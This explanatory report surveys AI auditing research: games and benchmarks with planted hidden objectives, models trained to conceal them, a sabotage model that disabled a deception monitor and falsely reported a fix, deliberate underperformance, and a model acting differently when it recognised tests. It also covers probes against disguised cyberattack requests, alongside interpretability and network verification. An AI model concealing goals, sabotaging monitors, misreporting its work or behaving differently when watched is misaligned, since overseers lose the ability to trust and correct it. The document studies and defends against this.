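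However, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model and failed with one trained without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the tool may have worked largely as a search engine for incriminating text. Such a tool would be little help in auditing a model whose objective did not come from particular documents.

### Natural language autoencoders

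A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text rather than as a list of features. It has two parts, each a modified copy of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone.

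Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. This share is zero if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and one if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

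The method has also helped researchers investigate a real fault. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

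The method also helped in the 2025 game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read a description of the model's activations that mentioned reward-model biases.

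An auditor who wins 15% of the time still misses the objective in about six games out of seven. These auditors also had a hint, because the researchers applied the tool to a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

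Auditors who could search only the documents from the first stage of training got no benefit from the new tool, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once. They did better than auditors with all the training data, who assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

The descriptions can also mislead. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. But the researchers found these patterns in claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might add a plausible inference that the activation doesn't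 contain.

Auditors can test a description by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The tool is therefore useful for suggesting explanations, but auditors need other evidence before accepting one.

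### AuditBench

Success on a single model can't show how well a tool works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour is flattering every user, another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect.

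The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. At this stage, many models revealed the behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report rates of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on demonstrations.

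The researchers then trained the models to conceal their behaviours, again in two ways. The weaker method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method also used the models' earlier admissions as examples of what to avoid, and in the first release it reduced the rate of admissions to about 2% or less.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of tool and target.

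| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write a user's messages, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
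| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last of these are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which also read or alter the model's internals, helped most on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on demonstrations with the same concealment. With the stronger concealment, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points.

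The training method mattered even more than the choice of tool. Having the target continue raw text worked 87% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment and 83% with the stronger. The overall figure was 58%, so the average for models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. This makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce similar text when asked to continue a document. On the hardest group, models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

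### Why good tools helped so little

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation but did little to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Asking the target to continue raw text was a good tool, but the investigator never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Automated prompts helped because a second model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time, so the investigator didn't have to think of them.

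Tools also distracted the investigator. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and many of those questions were about ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have.

Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. In the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for faked answers. The same tool worked well on another model, where the investigator saw features about AI governance and asked about regulation. With the tool, the investigator found that model's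 bias against AI laws in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

These findings suggest that a better investigator would use the same tools more effectively. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it, so the success rates probably understate how well a stronger agent would do. But a stronger target might also conceal its behaviour better.

### Training a model to report on itself

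Another approach avoids much of the investigation. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained a single add-on, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter can reveal behaviours it was not trained on when attached to a new version of the same model.

An investigator with the adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. The next best tool reached 53% in the researchers' comparison, but the best black-box tool reached 58% in the corrected AuditBench figures, so the adapter may have no real lead. On a replica of the model from the 2025 game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model preferences, compared with two without it. The adapter never revealed the objective behind them.

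The adapter also gave a weak signal in a game that auditors had lost. In that game, the UK AI Security Institute had tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform, and none was reliable. With the adapter, 33% of these models' answers described deliberate underperformance of some kind, compared with 16% of answers from other models with hidden behaviours. An answer describing it therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

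### Catching an open saboteur

An audit should at least catch a model that makes no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for deception, disabled the checks and reported that the program was fixed.

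An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human researcher had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is a more promising role for a person than approving every command, because the software has already picked out the cases most worth reading.

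The audit caught all three saboteurs, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a high catch rate. An audit that catches 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Two harmless models are also far too few to estimate how often the audit raises false alarms. The saboteurs were easy to catch because they sometimes took plainly destructive actions. The researchers expect subtle underperformance that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

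### What a clean audit is worth

The value of a clean audit depends on the share of hidden objectives the audit catches and on how likely a hidden objective was beforehand. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80% of hidden objectives, 920 models pass, and 20 of them have one. A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 2%. If the audit catches only 30%, 970 models pass and 70 of them have a hidden objective, so the chance falls only to about 7%.

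In general, if p is the prior chance, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, the odds after a clean audit are

p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/(1 − a)

With no false alarms, an 80% catch rate cuts the odds by 80%, while a 30% catch rate cuts them by only 30%. The table applies the formula to rates from the games, again assuming a 10% prior chance and no false alarms.

| Audit | Catch rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
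|---|---|---|
| One AI agent, 2025 game | 13% | 8.8% |
| Many agents pooled, 2025 game | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench's best tool, models trained on demonstrations | 31% | 7.1% |
| AuditBench's best tool, models trained on documents | 85% | 1.6% |

The AuditBench rows come from a test that is easier than a real audit. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor would have to decide whether any of the ten guesses was right. AuditBench has no harmless models, so it can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag one.

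False alarms make an audit's flags much less reliable but have little effect on its clean results. If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an audit catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the sound models, a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of having a hidden objective, down from 10% before the audit. But the audit flags 180 sound models along with 80 that have a hidden objective, so a flag is correct only 31% of the time. A developer who sees many false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones.

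Repeating an audit helps only if a later attempt can find an objective that earlier ones missed. Suppose there is a 10% prior chance that a model has a planted objective, and an audit catches half of such objectives on average. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of finding any objective, ten clean audits reduce the 10% to about one in 9,000. But if the audit always finds the same half of objectives and never finds the rest, ten clean audits leave the chance at 5.3%, the same as one. The AuditBench results suggest that real audits fall between these two cases. With chat alone, the investigator found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but almost never found some of the others. A second audit is therefore worth more if it uses different methods.

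### Whether planted objectives are a fair test

These calculations apply to a real model only if auditors catch natural objectives about as often as planted ones. Planted objectives are probably easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 specially trained models with those of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the training even when the models processed unrelated text. They concluded that such traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training uses varied data and has many aims, so its effects should be weaker and more spread out.

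The comparison also required a copy of the model from before the special training. An objective that developed gradually might have no clear starting point, and earlier copies might already have part of it. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar problem by training their adapter on a model that already had the hidden behaviour. With the adapter, the model revealed the behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later.

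On the other hand, the researchers trained their models to conceal the planted objectives, which may make these harder to find than accidental ones. Before that training, the AuditBench models trained on documents revealed their behaviours about half the time. A capable model might still learn to hide an objective without being trained to.

Audits do find some faults that nobody planted. Besides the unexpected Russian answers, a check of the AuditBench models found that some continued past the end of their own replies and wrote the user's next message. The researchers traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it, and repeated their experiments. However, both faults were plainly visible in the models' answers, and the faults that auditors found can't show how many they missed.

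Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them will best resemble a future frontier model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the test models' training data. Both changes would make the games more realistic, although the objectives would still be planted.

Developers could also estimate the catch rate for faults that nobody planted by having two teams audit the same model separately. If one team finds 15 faults and the other finds 10 of those 15, the second team's catch rate is about 67%. The estimate would be too high if both teams used similar tools, because faults that neither could detect would not be counted. It would also be more informative about common faults than about a single well-hidden objective.

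## Reading a model's internal states before and after release

Auditors struggle to find a hidden objective partly because they don't know what to look for. It is easier to check a model's activations for one known state, such as a sign that the model has recognised a test. Developers now do this before releasing a model and use similar checks afterwards to screen users' messages. The checks have exposed a weakness in safety tests, and they can screen messages with very little computation. They still make too many errors to determine on their own whether a model is safe or a user is dangerous.

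### A perfect score on tests the model recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model never took the harmful action, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did about 11% of the time. But in more than 80% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

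Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The simplest way to correct for it is to discard the answers that mention a test. That would leave fewer than 20 answers, and even 20 answers without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The correction also assumes that the model mentions a test whenever it recognises one.

Anthropic's researchers therefore looked inside the model for signs that it recognized tests. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, to compare an early version from the last phase of training with the finished model. On the tempting scenarios, features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among the ten whose activity grew most. Their activity hardly changed on ordinary documents. The researchers measured activity only on the text of the scenarios, so the model's remarks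 about tests can't explain the increase.

### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it. They collected 14 directions that seemed to represent it, where a direction v is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations h. Ten came from features of sparse autoencoders. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example:

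v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

While the model worked on a test, the researchers subtracted a multiple of one direction from its activations at every position in the text:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. If α is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The researchers found workable values by trial and error.

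| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unaltered model | Harmful actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these suppressions led to harmful actions. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test, but it deleted them when one direction was suppressed. This suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's answer even when the answer doesn't mention it.

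Any strong interference with a network might make it behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten features chosen at random. The model then took no harmful actions, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. Some of the 14 directions might represent ethical behaviour as well as recognition, and this is harder to rule out. Anthropic thinks it is less likely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

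The researchers also checked whether recognizing a test mattered when nobody intervened in the model. They took 1,000 answers from an earlier version and looked at those that did not mention a test. The activity of four features connected with recognition predicted which of these answers were harmful, but only slightly better than chance.

### What the experiment says about the model

The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results. It comes from an altered model in scenarios far more tempting than most real work, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use. The experiment does show that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognizing that it was being tested, so the score made the model look safer than it was.

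Recognizing the tests did not fully explain Sonnet 4.5's better behavior. Even its worst result was below Sonnet 4's 11%, and on research sabotage Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi writes that the model also improved on tests it could not have told apart from real use.

When the model misbehaved with its recognition of tests suppressed, it most often complied with harmful instructions or went along with a scenario that steered it towards harm, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. That would be less sinister than a plan to fool the testers, but the score would mislead a developer who relied on it either way.

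### Evaluation awareness in late 2026

Later Claude models recognise tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an AI investigator read the model's internals during automated audits, and a judge scored the investigator's findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge connected recognition of a test to one of the model's concrete choices in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%.

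cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but hardly anything about how this changes its behaviour. The omission matters because the possible error grows quickly with the rate of recognition. Suppose that a model never misbehaves in the tests where recognition affects it, and misbehaves at its normal rate in the others. If recognition affects a share s of the tests, then

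normal rate = measured rate / (1 − s)

With s at 43%, the normal rate is 1.75 times the measured rate. If s rose to 90%, it would be ten times as high. The formula gives a worst case, since recognition can shape a choice without preventing misbehaviour. But a developer can't tell how close a model is to the worst case without measuring how recognition affects its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its safety argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. At least one system card after Sonnet 4.5's also has a section on suppressing this awareness, so Anthropic has a method for measuring its effect. A developer could publish the rate of harmful actions with and without suppression for every new model, along with the results for random features.

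Making tests more realistic would help too, but this may get harder as models improve. The alternative is to train a model to behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. The suppression experiment could then check whether the training worked, because suppressing the recognition should not change the model's behaviour.

After studying the July 2026 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

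### How a probe works

After release, a developer can use activations to watch for misuse. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

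To train a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a developer collects messages that experts have labelled harmful or harmless and runs them through the language model. An algorithm then adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the harmful messages and close to 0 for the rest. In use, the system flags any message whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.

Probes add little computation because the language model already computes x to answer. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read each message. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

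### Where the Gemini probes failed

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest probe computes w·x for each token and averages the results. Kramár and colleagues trained such a probe on short messages. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of computer code.

The failure comes from averaging, because a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt and barely moves the average. Using the highest score instead solves this problem but causes false alarms. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, and the chances are independent, 59% of harmless prompts of that length will contain at least one. A probe that combined 20 such maximum scores missed none of the long attacks, but it also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

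Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design, which computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the messages.

| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
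| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

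On a combined measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the selected probe had an error of 2.6%, slightly worse than Flash's 2.0%, though the difference could be due to chance. Coming this close at such a low cost is a considerable success, and the probe did so without any long prompts in its training data. Training a probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

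If the probe classifies the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to Flash, the two together make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although here too the margins of error overlap.

The rows for gradual and disguised attacks are less reassuring. Two in five requests disguised as stories got past the selected probe, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. An average miss rate is a poor guide to how often persistent attackers succeed, because they can reuse any disguise that works.

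### One harmful message in a million

Even a very accurate probe raises mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose that one message in a million is harmful, and that a probe catches every harmful message but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million messages, it flags the harmful one and about 1,000 others. This is the base-rate problem. In general, if π is the share of messages that are harmful, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

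πc / (πc + (1 − π)a)

In the example, about 0.1% of flags are correct. The catch rate is already perfect, so the developer could make half the flags correct only by cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million. The selected Gemini probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms for each harmful message.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when a message is flagged. Blocking 1,000 harmless users to stop one attacker would be hard to defend. Sending all 1,001 messages to human reviewers would be little better, because people who almost never see a real case tend to miss it. But a second automatic check takes little compute, and if it wrongly confirms 0.3% of the harmless messages, only three of the 1,000 false alarms remain.

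That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful. Both the probe and Flash raised far more false alarms on harmless questions about security than on ordinary prompts, so a second check would probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms on security professionals' questions.

Developers can also look at a user's messages together. If each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of being flagged and the mistakes are independent, a harmless user has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting three or more flags in 20 messages. An attacker who sends 20 harmful requests will almost certainly get at least three. This method is again least fair to people who work in security, because their harmless messages regularly resemble attacks.

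Watching for a model's own misconduct is harder than watching for misuse, because a probe has to learn from labelled examples. Experts can write thousands of requests for help with cyberattacks, but nobody has a large collection of cases in which a frontier model really tried to deceive its developers. Tools that need no labels have been weaker so far. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

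Many monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of how the model reaches its decisions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

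### The dispute over what interpretability can deliver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Amodei thought it unacceptable for people to depend on such systems without knowing how they work. Behavioural tests can't rule out that a model is hiding something, so developers need a way to look inside it, much as doctors use a scan. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

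Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped write the Gemini study, doubted that interpretability would ever be so reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda pointed out that the tools give an incomplete picture. They may find a sign of deception, but showing that there is none requires confidence that they have missed nothing important. Nanda concluded that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, since behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses.

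*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its field as an attempt to understand the computations behind a network's abilities. The sharpest criticism of this work came from Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who called it misguided in a May 2025 article. They argued that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody can compress billions of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They added that years of work had produced few practical tools. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity rather than individual parts.

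Nanda's team has since changed its approach. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described a plan to work on safety problems in today's models and to judge methods by how well they do on tasks with measurable results. The talk's first example was Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5.

That example partly supports both sides. Some of the directions came from simple pairs of prompts, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and the probes for Gemini don't explain any mechanism either. But the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool from the mechanistic tradition, to find that features for fake content had grown during training. They could then test the effect of those features without a full account of how the model works.

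### The new evidence on individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate sides. In preliminary checks of one open language model, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on how broadly one defines a job and whether weak activations count, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

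Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One of their neurons is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but for both the neuron adds the word "John". They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

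If these findings hold up, the parts of a network are easier to read than most researchers had thought, which removes one reason for pessimism. They don't answer the objection about size. Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models by switching off the least active neurons for each token until the predictions became slightly worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

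Size also supports Nanda's argument about proving that something is absent. Suppose that a model needs 5,000 neurons for each token and that researchers can explain 97% of them. That leaves 150 unexplained neurons per token, and explaining the others individually would still not show what they do together. An auditor could learn a great deal about such a model and still be unable to rule out deception.

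The criticism that this work has no practical use looks weaker than it did in 2025. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in specially trained models. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which an ordinary test of the model's answers could easily miss.

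Anthropic concluded from the work on Sonnet 4.5 that inspecting a model's internals can also reveal where good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. It recommended making such inspections a standard part of safety assessment before release. Developers can't test every situation, so a tool that showed them which test results to distrust would help them a lot. This aim is more modest than Amodei's, and researchers can check progress towards it by predicting from a model's internals where its good behaviour will fail and then testing it there.

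## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

An auditor who reads a model's activations can find faults but can't show that none remain. If the network is small and the requirement is precise, a mathematical proof can rule out any violation. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Verification programs can now prove or disprove each of the standard properties for an early version of its networks in under two minutes. The same networks can still guide a drone into a collision, because each property covers only one decision. Proofs about language models are so far much weaker, and many of the properties people care about have no mathematical definition.

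### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The designers of ACAS Xu worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction it lies in, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score: carry on, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

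Engineers had tested an earlier system of this kind in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even a perfect record in that many would allow a failure rate of two in a million. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of the networks instead. One of their ten properties is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not advise carrying on. Formally, the inputs must satisfy

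1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet

−0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians

relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite)

drone's speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

and for every such input, "carry on" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing.

### Bounding and splitting

A toy network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

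h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

The simplest approach is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but don't prove the claim, because the calculation allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1. That can't happen, since each is positive only when the other is zero. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating what a network can do.

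Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would have led to a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

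y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, show how h₁ and h₂ depend on x₁ and x₂. But the lines are loose in the middle. When x₁ = x₂, the network outputs 0 but the bound is still 1. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove the property, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

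### Why the cases multiply

Each split on a neuron doubles the number of cases, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network. In practice, many neurons don't need to be split because the bounds show that they are always positive or always zero for the inputs in question. Each split also tightens the bounds, so fewer of the remaining neurons need splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was enough. The property about head-on intruders took about 1,240 splits per network.

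No known method avoids the explosion for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that it is an NP-complete problem to decide whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. The problem belongs to the class NP because anyone who is given a counterexample can check it quickly by running the network. It is among the hardest in that class because a network can encode any logic puzzle of a standard type, in which each variable is 0 or 1 and every clause must be true. A clause such as "a or b or not c" becomes

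1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A final neuron adds up the n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles fast, which most computer scientists think impossible. The result concerns the worst case, though, and a particular network may be easy.

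Modern verifiers combine the two techniques in a loop called branch and bound. The verifier computes linear bounds and stops if they prove the property. It also searches for a counterexample. If neither succeeds, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part, using a graphics processor to handle many parts at once. Splitting the input ranges often makes sense for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. For image networks, which have thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

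The verifier also has some choice of lines. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, so the verifier can search for the α that gives the tightest final bound.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of these programs compete every year, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report one year's results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions concerned tiny sentence classifiers, and without these it settled 91%.

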